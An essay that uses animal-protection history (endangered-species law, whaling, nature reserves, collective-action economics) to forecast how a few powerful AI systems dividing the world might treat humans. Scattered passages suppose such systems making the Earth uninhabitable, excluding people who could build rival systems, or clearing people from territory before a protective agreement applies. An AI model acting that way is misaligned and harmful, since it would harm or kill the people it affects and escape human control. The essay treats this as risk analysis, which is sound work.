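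The estimates from the mouse experiment suggest that if everyone who agrees gets €10 regardless of what the others do, and people learn what to expect from each other, about 71% would eventually agree and the mice would survive about 93% of the time. Under the rule the experiment actually used, the same estimates predict that nearly everyone who weighs consequences would eventually take the money.

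To forecast how AI systems would treat people, we therefore first need to know what happens if the systems disagree. The mice lived unless somebody consented to their deaths. If each of five AI systems could do as it liked with its own territory, and one could make the whole Earth uninhabitable by covering its share with factories and heating the air, people would be in the same position as the mice that died. A second system that cared about people could do little to protect them by refusing to join in. It would need the means to stop the first system or pay it to stop. Experiments on teams of AI agents could test whether AI systems would also excuse themselves by pointing to each other, as the participants in Bonn apparently did.

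### Concern that leaves no trace in a market

Economists have a theoretical version of the same problem. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011) asked when people who care about others would behave in a competitive market exactly as if they were selfish. In the theory, every trader in such a market is too small to affect prices.

Their answer depends on a condition called *separability*. A person's preferences are separable if the way she ranks the things she might buy for herself doesn't depend on what other people have. Her overall satisfaction can then be written as

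*U* = *V*(*m*(*x*), *y*),

where *x* is what she consumes, *m* is the satisfaction she gets from it, *y* is what everyone else consumes, and *V* rises whenever *m* rises. She may care enormously about *y*. But she can't change *y* by shopping, because she is too small to move prices, so the best she can do is to make *m* as large as her budget allows. A selfish person with the same tastes would do the same. The researchers proved that separability is both sufficient and necessary for people's purchases to be independent of how others are doing. When it holds, no amount of data on what people buy will reveal whether they care about each other.

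Despite this result, the concern can still matter, and the market can leave it unsatisfied. Economics textbooks prove that a competitive market of selfish people leaves no change that everyone would welcome. Dufwenberg and colleagues showed that this guarantee generally fails when people care about others. Everyone might prefer that the rich had less and the poor had more, and they could vote for that change even if they had no way to bring it about through what they buy.

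The theorem is about what other people consume, so applying it to animals requires an extra assumption, that shoppers treat the number of caged hens as something they can't affect. Many probably do, but they are wrong. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated that when a shopper gives up one egg, production falls by about 0.9 of an egg. The price drops slightly, so other people eat the remaining tenth. A shopper who knew this and cared about hens would have a reason to buy differently, and some do. Ziegler and colleagues describe an earlier Swiss experiment in which consumers chose the fair product 14 percentage points less often in a market than when deciding individually, which is some loss of concern but far from all of it.

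The theorem applies even less well to a handful of very powerful AI systems. Each would own a large share of everything, and its purchases would move prices a great deal. If one of them wanted people to keep their land, it would know that buying land would affect whether they did.

### Voting for cage-free eggs and buying the others

People have voted for farm animal protections that they don't choose as shoppers. Ballot measures against cages have passed comfortably in American states where most shoppers were still buying eggs from caged hens. Norwood, who also helped repeat the slaughterhouse poll, examined this *vote-buy gap* with Glynn Tonsor and Lusk in a 2019 paper, *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*.

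Some of the gap could arise because voters and shoppers are not quite the same people. People who don't vote buy eggs, and so do bakeries. But Paul and colleagues (2019) also reproduced the gap in an experiment on cage-free eggs, so differences in who votes can't fully explain it.

One explanation is that a vote can affect far more hens than a purchase. A woman might happily pay $40 a year to get every hen in her state out of a cage. Cage-free eggs cost an extra dollar a dozen, and her household eats 40 dozen a year. If she buys them, she pays the extra $40 and frees fewer than two hens, since one hen lays about 300 eggs a year. If the state bans cages, she pays the same $40 and all the hens get out. She can vote for the ban and buy the cheaper eggs the same day without contradicting herself.

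A less flattering explanation is that her vote almost certainly won't decide the outcome. Buying the eggs costs her $40 every year, but if her vote has a one in a million chance of being decisive, voting for the ban raises her expected grocery bill by only 0.004 cents a year. Someone who hardly cares about hens can therefore vote for the ban because it feels decent.

Both explanations fit a pattern in which a comfortable majority votes for a ban on eggs from caged hens but few shoppers buy cage-free eggs. They predict different results in small groups. If ten households voted on which eggs they would all have to buy, each vote would have a good chance of deciding the outcome and costing the voter $40. People who wanted the ban for the hens' sake should still support it, while some of those who were only expressing a feeling should stop.

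The difference matters to the forecast because a group of AI systems would be closer in size to the ten households than to the population of California. Support that depends on a single vote being unlikely to change the result would be worthless in such a small group. If the first explanation is right, people would accept paying more for farm animals under a general rule than the tiny sums they spend as individuals suggest.

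### Small groups with a lot to lose

Most laws come from legislatures rather than ballot measures, and in a legislature the people who care most about a question can spend money and time on it all year. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat much larger ones in this kind of contest.

Suppose a ban on cages would cost 200 egg companies $1 million a year each, and 100 million people would each give $5 a year to have it. The ban would be worth $500 million a year to the public and cost the companies only $200 million. But a company with $1 million at stake has good reason to help pay for a lobbyist. A citizen who gives $5 to the campaign for the ban won't change the result, and will get the ban anyway if it passes. So most citizens keep their $5, and the legislature hears mainly from the egg companies. Olson's citizens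 are in much the same position as the people who thought they couldn't save the mice, since in both cases one person's choice seems to make no difference.

Taken alone, the argument wrongly implies that large groups don't organize. Olson argued that the successful ones give members something that outsiders can't have. The American Farm Bureau, one of his examples, attracted farmers partly by selling them insurance. A wildlife charity can offer a magazine and free entry to its reserves. This doesn't explain why many people give to animal charities and get nothing back, and Olson's critics have long complained that he underrated conviction. A group of 200 companies can also have trouble organizing, since each would like the others to pay the lobbyist.

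Olson's account does help explain why the same mild public sympathy can win a referendum and lose in a legislature for decades. It also suggests a way AI systems might do better than humans. A single system that wanted people to survive could negotiate for that itself, without having to recruit millions of allies who each cared a little. But the other systems would be a small group too, and each might gain much more from the land than this system would lose if the people living there did not survive.

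## Endangered-species law: weak concern written as a strict rule

The public won easily on endangered species in 1973, although Olson's argument implies that a small group with a lot to lose will usually beat a large public that cares a little. The Senate passed its version of the Endangered Species Act 92 to 0, and the House passed its own 390 to 12. The House approved the final text 355 to 4, and Richard Nixon signed it on December 28.

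The industries the act later restrained put up little resistance, mainly because few foresaw what it would forbid. Most members of Congress thought they were voting to protect bald eagles, grizzly bears and whales, and nobody could yet name a dam or a sawmill that would have to close. The text they passed was strict, but the act's high support in polls that mention no trade-offs is compatible with quite mild concern.

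### How the act works

Protection begins when the government puts a species on a list. The Fish and Wildlife Service handles land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service handles most marine ones. A species is *endangered* if it is in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range, and *threatened* if it is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. Anyone can petition for a listing. Since 1982 the act has required officials to base listing decisions solely on data about the species, so they may not refuse to list a species because protecting it would be expensive.

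The definition's only exception is for insects that officials find to be pests whose protection would present an "overwhelming and overriding risk to man". If AI systems wrote a similar rule to protect humans, they might also exclude anyone who seriously endangered them. People who could build rival AI systems would be a much greater danger to them than a beetle is to humans.

Once an animal is listed as endangered, nobody may *take* it, even on their own land. Taking includes harassing, harming, hunting, wounding, killing and trapping. Officials also designate *critical habitat*, the areas essential to the species' conservation. They may weigh costs at this stage and leave an area out, unless doing so would cause the species to go extinct. Designation limits what federal agencies may do, permit or pay for there, but it doesn't turn the land into a reserve.

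The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes how officials review federal projects under Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act. An agency whose project may affect a listed species consults one of the two wildlife services. If the project is likely to harm the species, the service writes a formal opinion. If the service finds that the project would probably jeopardize the species' survival or damage its critical habitat, it must propose any workable alternative that would avoid this. If there is no such alternative, the agency needs an exemption to go ahead. Private projects that need a federal permit or federal money go through the same review.

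In practice, the review almost always ends with the Fish and Wildlife Service agreeing that the project can go ahead. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act*, counted 88,290 of the service's reviews over about seven years. They found no project that the service had stopped or extensively altered because it would jeopardize a species' survival. Malcom and Li worked for Defenders of Wildlife, which campaigns for the act, and their count leaves out projects that developers redesigned or abandoned before the review. Still, the rule is much less of a barrier than its wording suggests.

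The act also lets any citizen sue to enforce it, so one person who cares enough about a fish and can find a lawyer may be able to hold up a project that nearly everyone else wants. This resembles the rule under which the mice die only if all eight people agree.

### The snail darter and the dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In August 1973, a few months before the act became law, the zoologist David Etnier found an unfamiliar three-inch fish in the stretch of river the dam would flood. He called it the snail darter because it ate snails. Hank Hill, a law student at the University of Tennessee, asked his teacher Zygmunt Plater whether the fish would make a good subject for a term paper. They petitioned the Fish and Wildlife Service to list it, and the service did so in 1975.

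Hill and Plater sued TVA the next year, when the dam was about four-fifths complete. The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably destroy the fish's habitat but refused to stop construction. An appeals court ordered it stopped, and in June 1978 the Supreme Court upheld that order by six votes to three in *TVA v. Hill*. Chief Justice Warren Burger acknowledged that it might seem curious for a small fish to stop a nearly finished dam on which Congress had spent more than $100 million, but he read the act as an instruction to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". Congress had kept funding the dam after the fish was listed, but Burger held that ordinary spending bills did not create an exception. Justice Lewis Powell dissented and predicted that Congress would change the law.

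Congress did so within five months. It created the Endangered Species Committee, soon known as the God Squad, which consists of six senior federal officials and a representative of each affected state. The committee can exempt a project if it finds that the project has no reasonable alternative, has benefits that clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, and matters to the region or the nation.

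In January 1979 the committee considered Tellico and unanimously refused an exemption. Its staff had found that, even ignoring the money already spent, finishing the dam would cost about $700,000 a year more than it brought in. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist and a member of the committee, remarked that the project still did not pay when it was 95% complete, which he thought reflected poorly on the original design.

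Tellico is therefore poor evidence that Americans would put a species ahead of a large sum of money, although people often cite it that way. On the committee's figures, sparing the snail darter would have saved money. The dam went ahead anyway, because TVA and most of Tennessee's delegation in Congress wanted it. In June 1979 Representative John Duncan of Tennessee added a few lines to a spending bill, ordering TVA to finish the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act or any other law. The House accepted them in under a minute, without anyone reading them aloud. The Senate agreed by 48 votes to 44, Jimmy Carter signed the bill, and TVA closed the gates that November.

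The darters in that stretch of river died out, but the species survived. Biologists had already moved several hundred of the fish to the Hiwassee River, and in 1980 Etnier found more in a creek near Chattanooga. The Fish and Wildlife Service reclassified the species as threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in 2022. Ghezelayagh and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon*, concluded from genes and anatomy that the snail darter is an eastern population of the stargazing darter, an already known species, rather than a species of its own. Plater disputes this.

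### When the rule became expensive

The northern spotted owl was an expensive test of the law. After its listing in 1990, courts blocked most timber sales in the old federal forests of the Pacific Northwest, partly under other environmental laws, and logging there fell by more than 80%. In 1992 the exemption committee cleared 13 of 44 disputed sales in Oregon. An appeals court then ordered an inquiry into whether the White House had improperly lobbied the committee's members, and the government dropped its exemption request. The Congressional Research Service counts only one earlier exemption, granted in 1979 to the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming on condition that the builders protect whooping cranes downstream.

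Sawmill towns lost thousands of jobs, and Congress still did not repeal the act. Once a strict rule exists, its opponents need a majority to repeal it, and even mild public support is enough to make legislators reluctant to vote for that. Congress grants narrow exceptions more easily. In 2011 it used another spending bill to take wolves in Montana and Idaho off the list, overriding a judge who had just restored their protection.

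Several AI systems might also write a strict rule about people into their agreement because they expected it to demand little of them. But the act was strict largely because Congress didn't foresee the conflicts it would cause. If the Congress of 1973 had known about the disputes over Tellico, the spotted owl and the wolves, it would probably have written in more exceptions from the start. AI systems that could predict which land they would want would have less reason to promise anything "whatever the cost".

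### Few extinctions or few recoveries

Bittel (2026), in *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, an article for the campaign group NRDC, counts about 1,700 species listed since 1973, of which 32, or about 2%, have gone extinct. Very roughly 60 others, between 3% and 4%, have recovered enough to leave the list, including the bald eagle and the American alligator. Nearly all the rest are still on it. Defenders of the act cite the low extinction rate, while critics cite the low recovery rate.

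Noah Greenwald and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, estimated that the act had prevented about 291 extinctions. Most of the team worked for another campaign group, the Center for Biological Diversity. Their estimate depends on an assumed rate at which listed species would have died out without protection, which nobody can observe. Their breakdown of the losses is useful. Only 4 species had certainly gone extinct after receiving protection, and another 22 were possibly extinct. A further 71 were extinct or possibly extinct but were last seen before the act protected them.

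Critics reply that Congress wanted species to recover, not to stay on a list for fifty years. *Missing the Mark* (2023), from PERC, a think tank that favours property rights and markets in conservation, found that of the roughly 300 species the government had expected to recover by then, 13 had.

Both tests need a comparison with similar species that the government did not list. In *The effectiveness of the US endangered species act*, Paul Ferraro, Craig McIntosh and Monica Ospina (2007) matched listed species with unlisted ones that had been in similar condition. Listed species tended to improve if they received substantial government money, but those that received little did worse on average than their unlisted matches. This result may overstate any harm from listing, because officials may have listed species whose prospects were already worse in ways the data did not capture. It does suggest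 that the legal ban achieved little by itself.

Late listing also limits how far a species can recover. David Wilcove and colleagues found in *What Exactly Is an Endangered Species?* (1993) that the typical listed vertebrate was down to about 1,000 individuals when protection began, and the typical plant to fewer than 120. A rule that protected humans only once their numbers had fallen that low would come too late for almost everyone now alive.

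### Which species get the money

The act gives a listed toad much the same legal protection as a listed eagle, but officials have discretion over spending. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman examined how the government chose which vertebrates to list and how much it spent on each. In the years around 1990, about half of the money that agencies could assign to individual species went to ten species, all birds or mammals, including the bald eagle, the Florida panther and the grizzly bear.

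Metrick and Weitzman compared two kinds of influence on spending to protect species. Scientific characteristics included how endangered a species was and how few close relatives it had. What they called visceral characteristics included its size and whether it was a mammal or a bird. The visceral characteristics explained spending better. Other things being equal, larger animals got more money, and species in greater danger got less than safer ones. An official trying to prevent as many extinctions as possible would be unlikely to spend this way, though some of the pattern could be sensible, because a panther needs more land than a salamander and money spent on a hopeless case may be wasted.

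The strict rule did not remove the preference for large, attractive animals that also appears in surveys and donations. But in 2023 the Associated Press found that about half of the roughly $1.2 billion then spent each year went to salmon and steelhead trout on the West Coast. Much of that money reflects the usefulness of these fish to humans, because people catch and eat them and some tribes have treaty rights to them.

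### Clearing the land first

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in holes it digs in old living pines. For decades, if it settled on private land, the owner could lose the right to cut the timber around its nests, at a cost of up to about $200,000 per colony. An owner could avoid this loss by cutting the pines before they were old enough for the birds to nest in.

Suppose a stand of pine is worth $150,000 now and will be worth $200,000 in ten years. With no chance of woodpeckers, the owner may prefer to wait. But if there is a 40% chance that woodpeckers will arrive and make the timber worthless, waiting is worth 0.6 × $200,000 = $120,000 on average, so the owner does better to cut now. Woodpeckers on a neighbour's land raise that chance and make early cutting more attractive.

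Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) tested this in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, using more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. Owners were more likely to cut plots that were closer to known woodpeckers, and they cut the trees at a younger age. Lueck and Michael controlled for timber prices and land quality, but this was not an experiment, so land near woodpeckers might have differed in some other way. Early cutting is also legal, and owners don't have to say why they did it.

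The woodpecker survived despite this. From 1995 the government offered landowners "safe harbor" agreements, which promised that if they improved their land for the woodpecker, any new birds would bring no new restrictions. Numbers rose on private land under these agreements and on military bases, and in 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service moved the bird from endangered to threatened.

A group of AI systems could create the same incentive. If everyone expected an agreement that would protect people wherever they were living when it took effect, a system that wanted its territory empty would have a reason to remove the people there beforehand. Compensating the system for giving up the land would remove the incentive, as the safe harbor agreements partly did, but someone who cared about people would need enough resources to do this.

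### The act in 2026

The woodpecker rules rested on a 1975 regulation that defined "harm" to include destroying habitat if this killed or injured wildlife. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in 1995, but the Trump administration withdrew it in July 2026. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026), the change would allow drilling, mining and logging in important habitat so long as the animals themselves are not killed or injured. Officials called the old definition an intrusion on property rights and said they were returning the law to its original intent. According to Jones's *ESA Harm Rule Reshapes Wildlife Protection* (2026), the change took effect on September 14, and federal agencies still have duties toward critical habitat.

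Landowners now have less reason to clear land early, since they may be able to clear it later even with the birds nearby. The birds could therefore still lose their habitat. Stevenson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would block Trump ESA rule*, reported that Republican congressman Brian Fitzpatrick was sponsoring a bill to reverse the change.

The exemption committee had also met that spring, for only the fourth time. On March 31 it exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. The meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to the campaign page *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species* (Wyner, 2026). The government had most recently estimated that 51 Rice's whales lived in the Gulf. In 2025 the fisheries service had found that the industry could jeopardize the whale's survival unless ships took precautions against hitting it, which the companies had been doing.

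A clause that nobody had used before requires the committee to grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds one necessary for national security, so the committee did not have to find that drilling was worth more than the whale. Pete Hegseth made that finding, and OPB's *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reports that he pointed to Iran's efforts to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. He argued mainly that lawsuits threatened to halt production. The environmental groups challenging the exemption object, in a complaint published by Earthjustice, that he showed no actual conflict between protecting species and producing oil, only that a court might one day order a halt.

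The security clause lets one official allow a project that one determined objector could sometimes have stopped under the citizen-suit provision. This reversal did not require any change in public concern for whales. Harvard EELP's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* notes that the order describes the exempted activities as including measures to avoid harm, so the practical effect is still uncertain. *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah 2026) reports that in June a Maryland judge dismissed an older suit over the 2025 review because the exemption had made it moot. The challenge to the exemption itself continued in Washington.

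The largest change came on December 3, 2026, when Donald Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is meant to speed up energy and construction projects. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) gives the votes as 62 to 33 in the Senate and 249 to 176 in the House. Opponents of a project now have 150 days to challenge a general environmental review, and a court that finds a flaw can only send the review back for correction. The bill published by the U.S. Senate, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), also had a part on endangered species, with sections on project review timelines, lawsuits, listing decisions and letting states take over reviews.

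Specialists disagree about what this will do to wildlife. A letter from Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues (2026), *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, listed the weakening of the Endangered Species Act among the bill's twelve most harmful provisions. The law professors who signed it included Plater, who had argued the snail darter's case before the Supreme Court. They complained that the text had received no hearing and was attached to an unrelated tax bill, much as the order to finish Tellico had been attached to a spending bill. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, wrote that the bill "effectively repeals" the Endangered Species Act. Tim Male reached the opposite conclusion in a fact sheet for the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, *BAAJA is a Net Positive for Endangered Species*. Agencies have barely begun to apply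 the law, so there are no results yet to show who is right.

The 249 to 176 vote was on a large package that also covered power lines and gas pipelines, so it was less clearly a vote on wildlife than the 390 to 12 vote. Even so, the protection the Endangered Species Act provides has changed a great deal in one year, without a matching fall in public support.

Judges were still enforcing the rest of the law. In August an appeals court found that the Fish and Wildlife Service had acted arbitrarily in its plan for Utah prairie dogs (Cheuk 2026, *Appeals court rules Trump conservation plan failed to protect Utah prairie dogs*). In November a judge faulted officials for reviewing only the sale of seabed mining rights off American Samoa and not the mining that would follow (Williams 2026, *Federal judge rules against administration in American Samoa seabed mining lease*).

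Courts are less help to a species when the government agrees with those challenging its listing. Texas sued to overturn the listing of the dunes sagebrush lizard, and the Fish and Wildlife Service settled by agreeing to scrap the listing (Law360, *Texas Judge OKs Deal Cutting Lizard's ESA Listing*). When the government made clear that it would stop defending the lesser prairie-chicken's listing, an appeals court let two environmental groups defend it (Law360, *5th Circ. Says Enviro Groups Timely In Prairie-Chicken Fight*).

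### Whether concern saved the whales

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted to suspend all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, just over the three-quarters that the treaty requires. Whaling was no longer very profitable by then, which weakens the vote as evidence for the animal analogy, but supporters can reasonably cite it as an example of many governments jointly giving up killing a group of large animals.

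Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. The yearly catch peaked at more than 70,000 in the early 1960s and had fallen below 20,000 before the commission voted to stop whaling, because the most valuable species had become scarce. Petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in lamps, soap and margarine. Britain, the Netherlands, the United States and Australia had already closed their whaling industries. The commission's membership had more than doubled in about a decade, and most of the new members had no whalers, so they had almost nothing to lose by voting to stop.

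Falling profits can't be the whole explanation, because they don't reliably save a species. The mathematician Colin Clark showed why in *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973). Suppose a stock of whales is worth $100 million and grows by 4% a year. Whalers who take only the growth earn $4 million a year. If they kill every whale and invest the money at 8%, they earn $8 million a year. The rising cost of finding the last few whales may stop them in time, but a fleet hunting a more common species will still shoot a rare whale when it comes across one.

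The commission's majority kept the whaling ban even when some hunting would probably have been safe. The commission accepted its scientists' cautious method for setting catch limits in 1994, and some stocks of minke whale, a small and fairly common species, could probably have supported a catch. If governments had cared about whales only as a resource, they should have allowed hunting again. But by then many objected to killing whales at all, which is closer to animal welfare than to conservation. So the ban probably passed mostly because whaling had become less profitable, but concern for whales has played a larger part in keeping it.

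The commission's decision rule also let a government opt out by filing a formal objection. Norway objected and still hunts minke whales. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection when the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It lost that access a few years later anyway, continued whaling under an exception for scientific research, and left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial hunting. The American threat is one of the few cases in this history of a country using something of value to make another country spare whales. Norway and Japan together now kill several hundred whales a year, and their whaling industries are so small that their governments have at times had to subsidize them.

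## Reserves and habitat: protection where it costs little

Most governments gave up whaling when there was little money left in it, and they have chosen land for nature reserves in a similar way. If people care only slightly about other species, we would expect them to protect habitat mainly where the land has few other uses. Reserves allow a better test of this than whales do, because there are hundreds of thousands of them and researchers can compare them with unprotected land. The results mostly support the prediction, although governments could have protected far more species for the same money.

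### A plateau and a valley

Suppose a country has two wild areas of 10,000 hectares each, a stony plateau and a river valley. Each has its own species of lark, and the public values the two places equally. Each year, ranchers could earn $20 a hectare from the plateau, and farmers $600 a hectare from the valley.

| | Plateau | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| What the public would give up each year to keep it wild | $1 million | $1 million |
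| Cost of sparing it each year | $200,000 | $6 million |
| Outcome | Reserve | Farmland |

A government that compares these sums will make the plateau a reserve and let farmers plough the valley. The country then protects half of its wild land, but the lark that lives in the valley dies out.

The reserve shows only that the public values a lark's habitat at more than $200,000 a year, and the ploughed valley only that this value is below $6 million. People could therefore create many reserves while caring very little about the animals, if the land was nearly worthless for other uses.

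The plateau is also safe only while protecting it costs little. If a company finds lithium under it worth $3 million a year, the same public will let the mine go ahead. A public that cares only a little can still save part of an expensive place if the place can be divided. In the valley, $1 million would pay farmers to leave about a sixth of the land wild, and some of the larks might survive there.

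### Progress towards 30%

In December 2022, nearly 200 countries, not including the United States, agreed in Montreal to conserve at least 30% of land and 30% of sea by 2030. The official count, kept by UNEP and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), was 17.6% of land and 8.4% of sea in 2024, according to IUCN's *World must act faster* (2024). EcoPortal's *El PNUMA destaca que los países evalúan en la COP17 su avance* (2026) gives UNEP's interim figures for October 2026 as 18.4% of land and 10% of sea. Protected land has been growing by about 0.4 percentage points a year and would have to grow by nearly 3 points a year to reach the target.

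According to a UN progress review, governments' existing promises would bring protected areas to 26% of land and 12% of sea by 2030 (Casey 2026, *We're not moving fast enough*). The review also scored progress on each of the 23 targets that countries adopted in Montreal. On the main indicators, the world was 25% of the way to the target for protected areas and 0% of the way to the target of halting human-caused extinctions (Dwyer 2026, *COP17*).

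Most of the recent growth was at sea. Countries protected about 5 million square kilometres of ocean in two years, an area larger than the European Union, but IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026) puts coverage of the high seas, which no country controls, at only 1.66%. Official protection can also mean very little. The *Protected Planet Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) found that just 2.8% of the ocean was in areas that ban fishing and other extraction or allow only light extraction. About two-thirds of the sea that counted as protected that year therefore had weaker rules, or rules not yet put into practice.

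### High, steep and far from roads

*High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009), the best-known study of where reserves lie, covers 147 countries. It divides each country into squares one kilometre across and tests whether elevation, slope, remoteness, farming potential and number of species predict which squares are in reserves. If governments had chosen sites at random, none of these characteristics would predict anything. The table shows the number of countries where each one made a statistically significant difference.

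| Land in reserves tends to be | Countries where this holds | Countries where the opposite holds |
|---|---|---|
| Farther from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Farther from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Steeper | 107 | 25 |
| Higher | 88 | 52 |
| Worse for farming | 76 | 56 |
| Richer in species | 50 | 80 |

The result for farming could be chance, but the model also included slope and remoteness. Steep land is hard to farm, so some of the effect of farming may have been counted as an effect of slope. Baldi, Texeira and colleagues (2017) found in *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas* that infertile soils, high ground and extreme climates have more than their share of reserves.

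Joppa and Pfaff also used these characteristics to estimate each square's chance of being in a reserve. In the median country, the estimated chance was three times as high for squares inside reserves as for squares outside. The strictest reserves were on even higher, steeper and more remote land than other reserves.

There are other possible explanations besides low cost. People like mountain scenery, so a country that created parks for their views would also protect steep land, though it would presumably want the parks near roads. A more serious difficulty is that farmers had cleared most of the good lowland before anyone thought of reserves, and a government can only protect the wild places that remain. Habitat still survived where land was cheap, but part of the pattern then reflects centuries of farming more than any recent decision about wildlife.

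There are exceptions to this pattern. Joppa and Pfaff note that the American system of wildlife refuges, which targets breeding birds, favours lower, more productive land with better soil. Duck hunters, who wanted birds to shoot, have helped pay for it since 1934 through a compulsory stamp. *Representation of Global and National Conservation Priorities by Colombia's Protected Area Network* found that land above 2,800 metres has more than its share of protection and land below 200 metres has less, but that the reserves still cover more of the species-rich land than chance would produce. The northern conifer forests are poor farmland, yet only 12% of them are protected, about the same as grasslands (13%), according to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026). Timber companies want some of those forests, and much of the rest is so remote that nobody has felt a need to protect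 it.

A reserve on land that nobody would have cleared changes very little. *Making parks make a difference* (Pressey et al., 2015) illustrates this with an imaginary forest region in which half the land is good for farming. The government protects 40% of the region, but 36 of those 40 percentage points are on land that farmers could not use anyway. Illegal clearing takes one of the 4 points on good land, so the reserves prevent the loss of 3% of the region. More than nine-tenths of the protected area makes no difference to how much forest survives.

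Real reserves do prevent some clearing. *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes* summarizes another study, in which Joppa and Pfaff compared reserves only with similar unprotected land. This lowered the apparent benefit of protection in 80% of countries, but protection still reduced the conversion of natural land in 75% of countries.

Strict reserves also lose less habitat than lenient ones. Campaign for Nature cites this as evidence that strict protection works, but strict reserves may lose less partly because they are on land that fewer people want. The same assessment found that 73% of more than 160,000 protected areas on land had lost some habitat between 2003 and 2019.

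### More species for the same money

Governments added a great deal of protected land after 2004, and from 2010 they had an international commitment to choose places that mattered for wildlife. Venter, Magrach and colleagues (2018), in *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations*, compared older reserves with those created from 2004 to 2014. Both seemed to avoid good farmland, and neither was concentrated where many threatened vertebrates live. The new reserves brought 85 threatened vertebrate species into the network for the first time. Better choices could have brought in 3,086 on the same area of land, or 2,553 at the same cost.

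This doesn't fit well with the simple account, in which people who care weakly about other species protect as many as their budget allows. If concern for species had determined the choice of sites as well as the budget, the same money would have protected many more species. The estimate comes from a computer program that could select any land in the world, with no landowners refusing to sell, so real governments would have achieved less. But the estimated difference is thirtyfold, so governments could have fallen far short of it and still protected many more species than they did.

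A likely reason is that the international targets counted area. A minister who has to protect 17% of a country gets the same credit for a hectare of desert as for a hectare of lowland forest, and protecting the desert meets less opposition. An earlier paper from Venter's group, *Targeting global protected area expansion for imperiled biodiversity* (2014), estimated that reaching 17% with the cheapest land would increase the number of threatened vertebrates with protection by only 6%. Spending one and a half times as much would give adequate protection to about five times as many. Governments that cared slightly more, or that set a better target, could therefore have protected many more threatened species.

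The same thing happens at sea. Conservationists call protected areas that displace no harmful activity *residual reserves*. *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves* (Fleury, O'Hara and colleagues, 2026) used data on 773 threatened marine species to plan reserves for the whole ocean in three ways. The first plan protected 30% of each species' range as cheaply as possible, the second reduced the harm to each species from fishing, shipping and habitat damage, and the third did both.

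| Plan | Share of ocean | Fishing revenue affected | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of each species' range | 30% | $10.9 billion | 17.3% |
| Less harm to each species | 12% | $6.5 billion | 19.6% |
| Both | 30% | $11.7 billion | 21.0% |

The plan aimed at reducing harm did more for wildlife than the first plan, on less than half the area and at a lower cost. But Fleury and colleagues call it probably unrealistic, because it would close the places where people earn the most from the sea. Their table counts only the costs to fishing, so it leaves out what the plan would cost shipping companies. By Mancur Olson's reasoning, a cheaper plan can meet more resistance if its costs fall heavily on a few fleets.

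Some evidence points the other way. Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Assessment* (2026), an online map, puts protection at 52% for Key Biodiversity Areas, the sites scientists have identified as most important for the survival of species, compared with 19.6% for land overall. Governments may be choosing better sites for reserves than they did before 2014. But biologists do much of their fieldwork in existing reserves, so they are more likely to discover important sites there.

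The wording of a concession to humans could therefore matter as much as the concern behind it. If AI systems promised to leave 30% of the world's land to people, they could meet more than half of that with Antarctica, Greenland and the Sahara, where hardly anyone lives. A promise to leave people in their homes might protect nearly everyone and use less land.

### When the land gains value

Governments can loosen a reserve's rules, shrink it or abolish it. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, 2019) documents 3,749 such changes in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. The changes removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, a little more than the area of Spain, and weakened the rules on another 1.66 million. According to Conservation International's summary, about 62% were related to industrial uses such as mining, oil, large-scale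 farming and roads. Another 28% involved land claims and local people's use of the land, and some of those may have corrected an injustice. PADDDtracker, a database that continues the count, listed more than 4,400 changes by 2020, with a similar share related to industry.

Some of these reserves were on land that had seemed worth little. Popular Science's *America’s been rolling back natural land protections since 1892* mentions that the United States cut land from Joshua Tree, in the Californian desert, for mining in 1950. In 1986 the country loosened the rules in eight national forests to allow ski lifts and similar construction. Ski resorts value steep ground that is nearly useless for farming. In 2017 the country approved oil and gas development in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, which is far from good farmland.

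More than three-quarters of the changes date from 2000 or later. Protection may be getting weaker, but there are also far more reserves than there used to be, and researchers can find recent legal changes more easily than old ones. The total loss is also small, equal to about 2% of the land now protected, so a typical reserve has lasted. But most reserves have not faced much of a test, because their land is still of little use to anyone.

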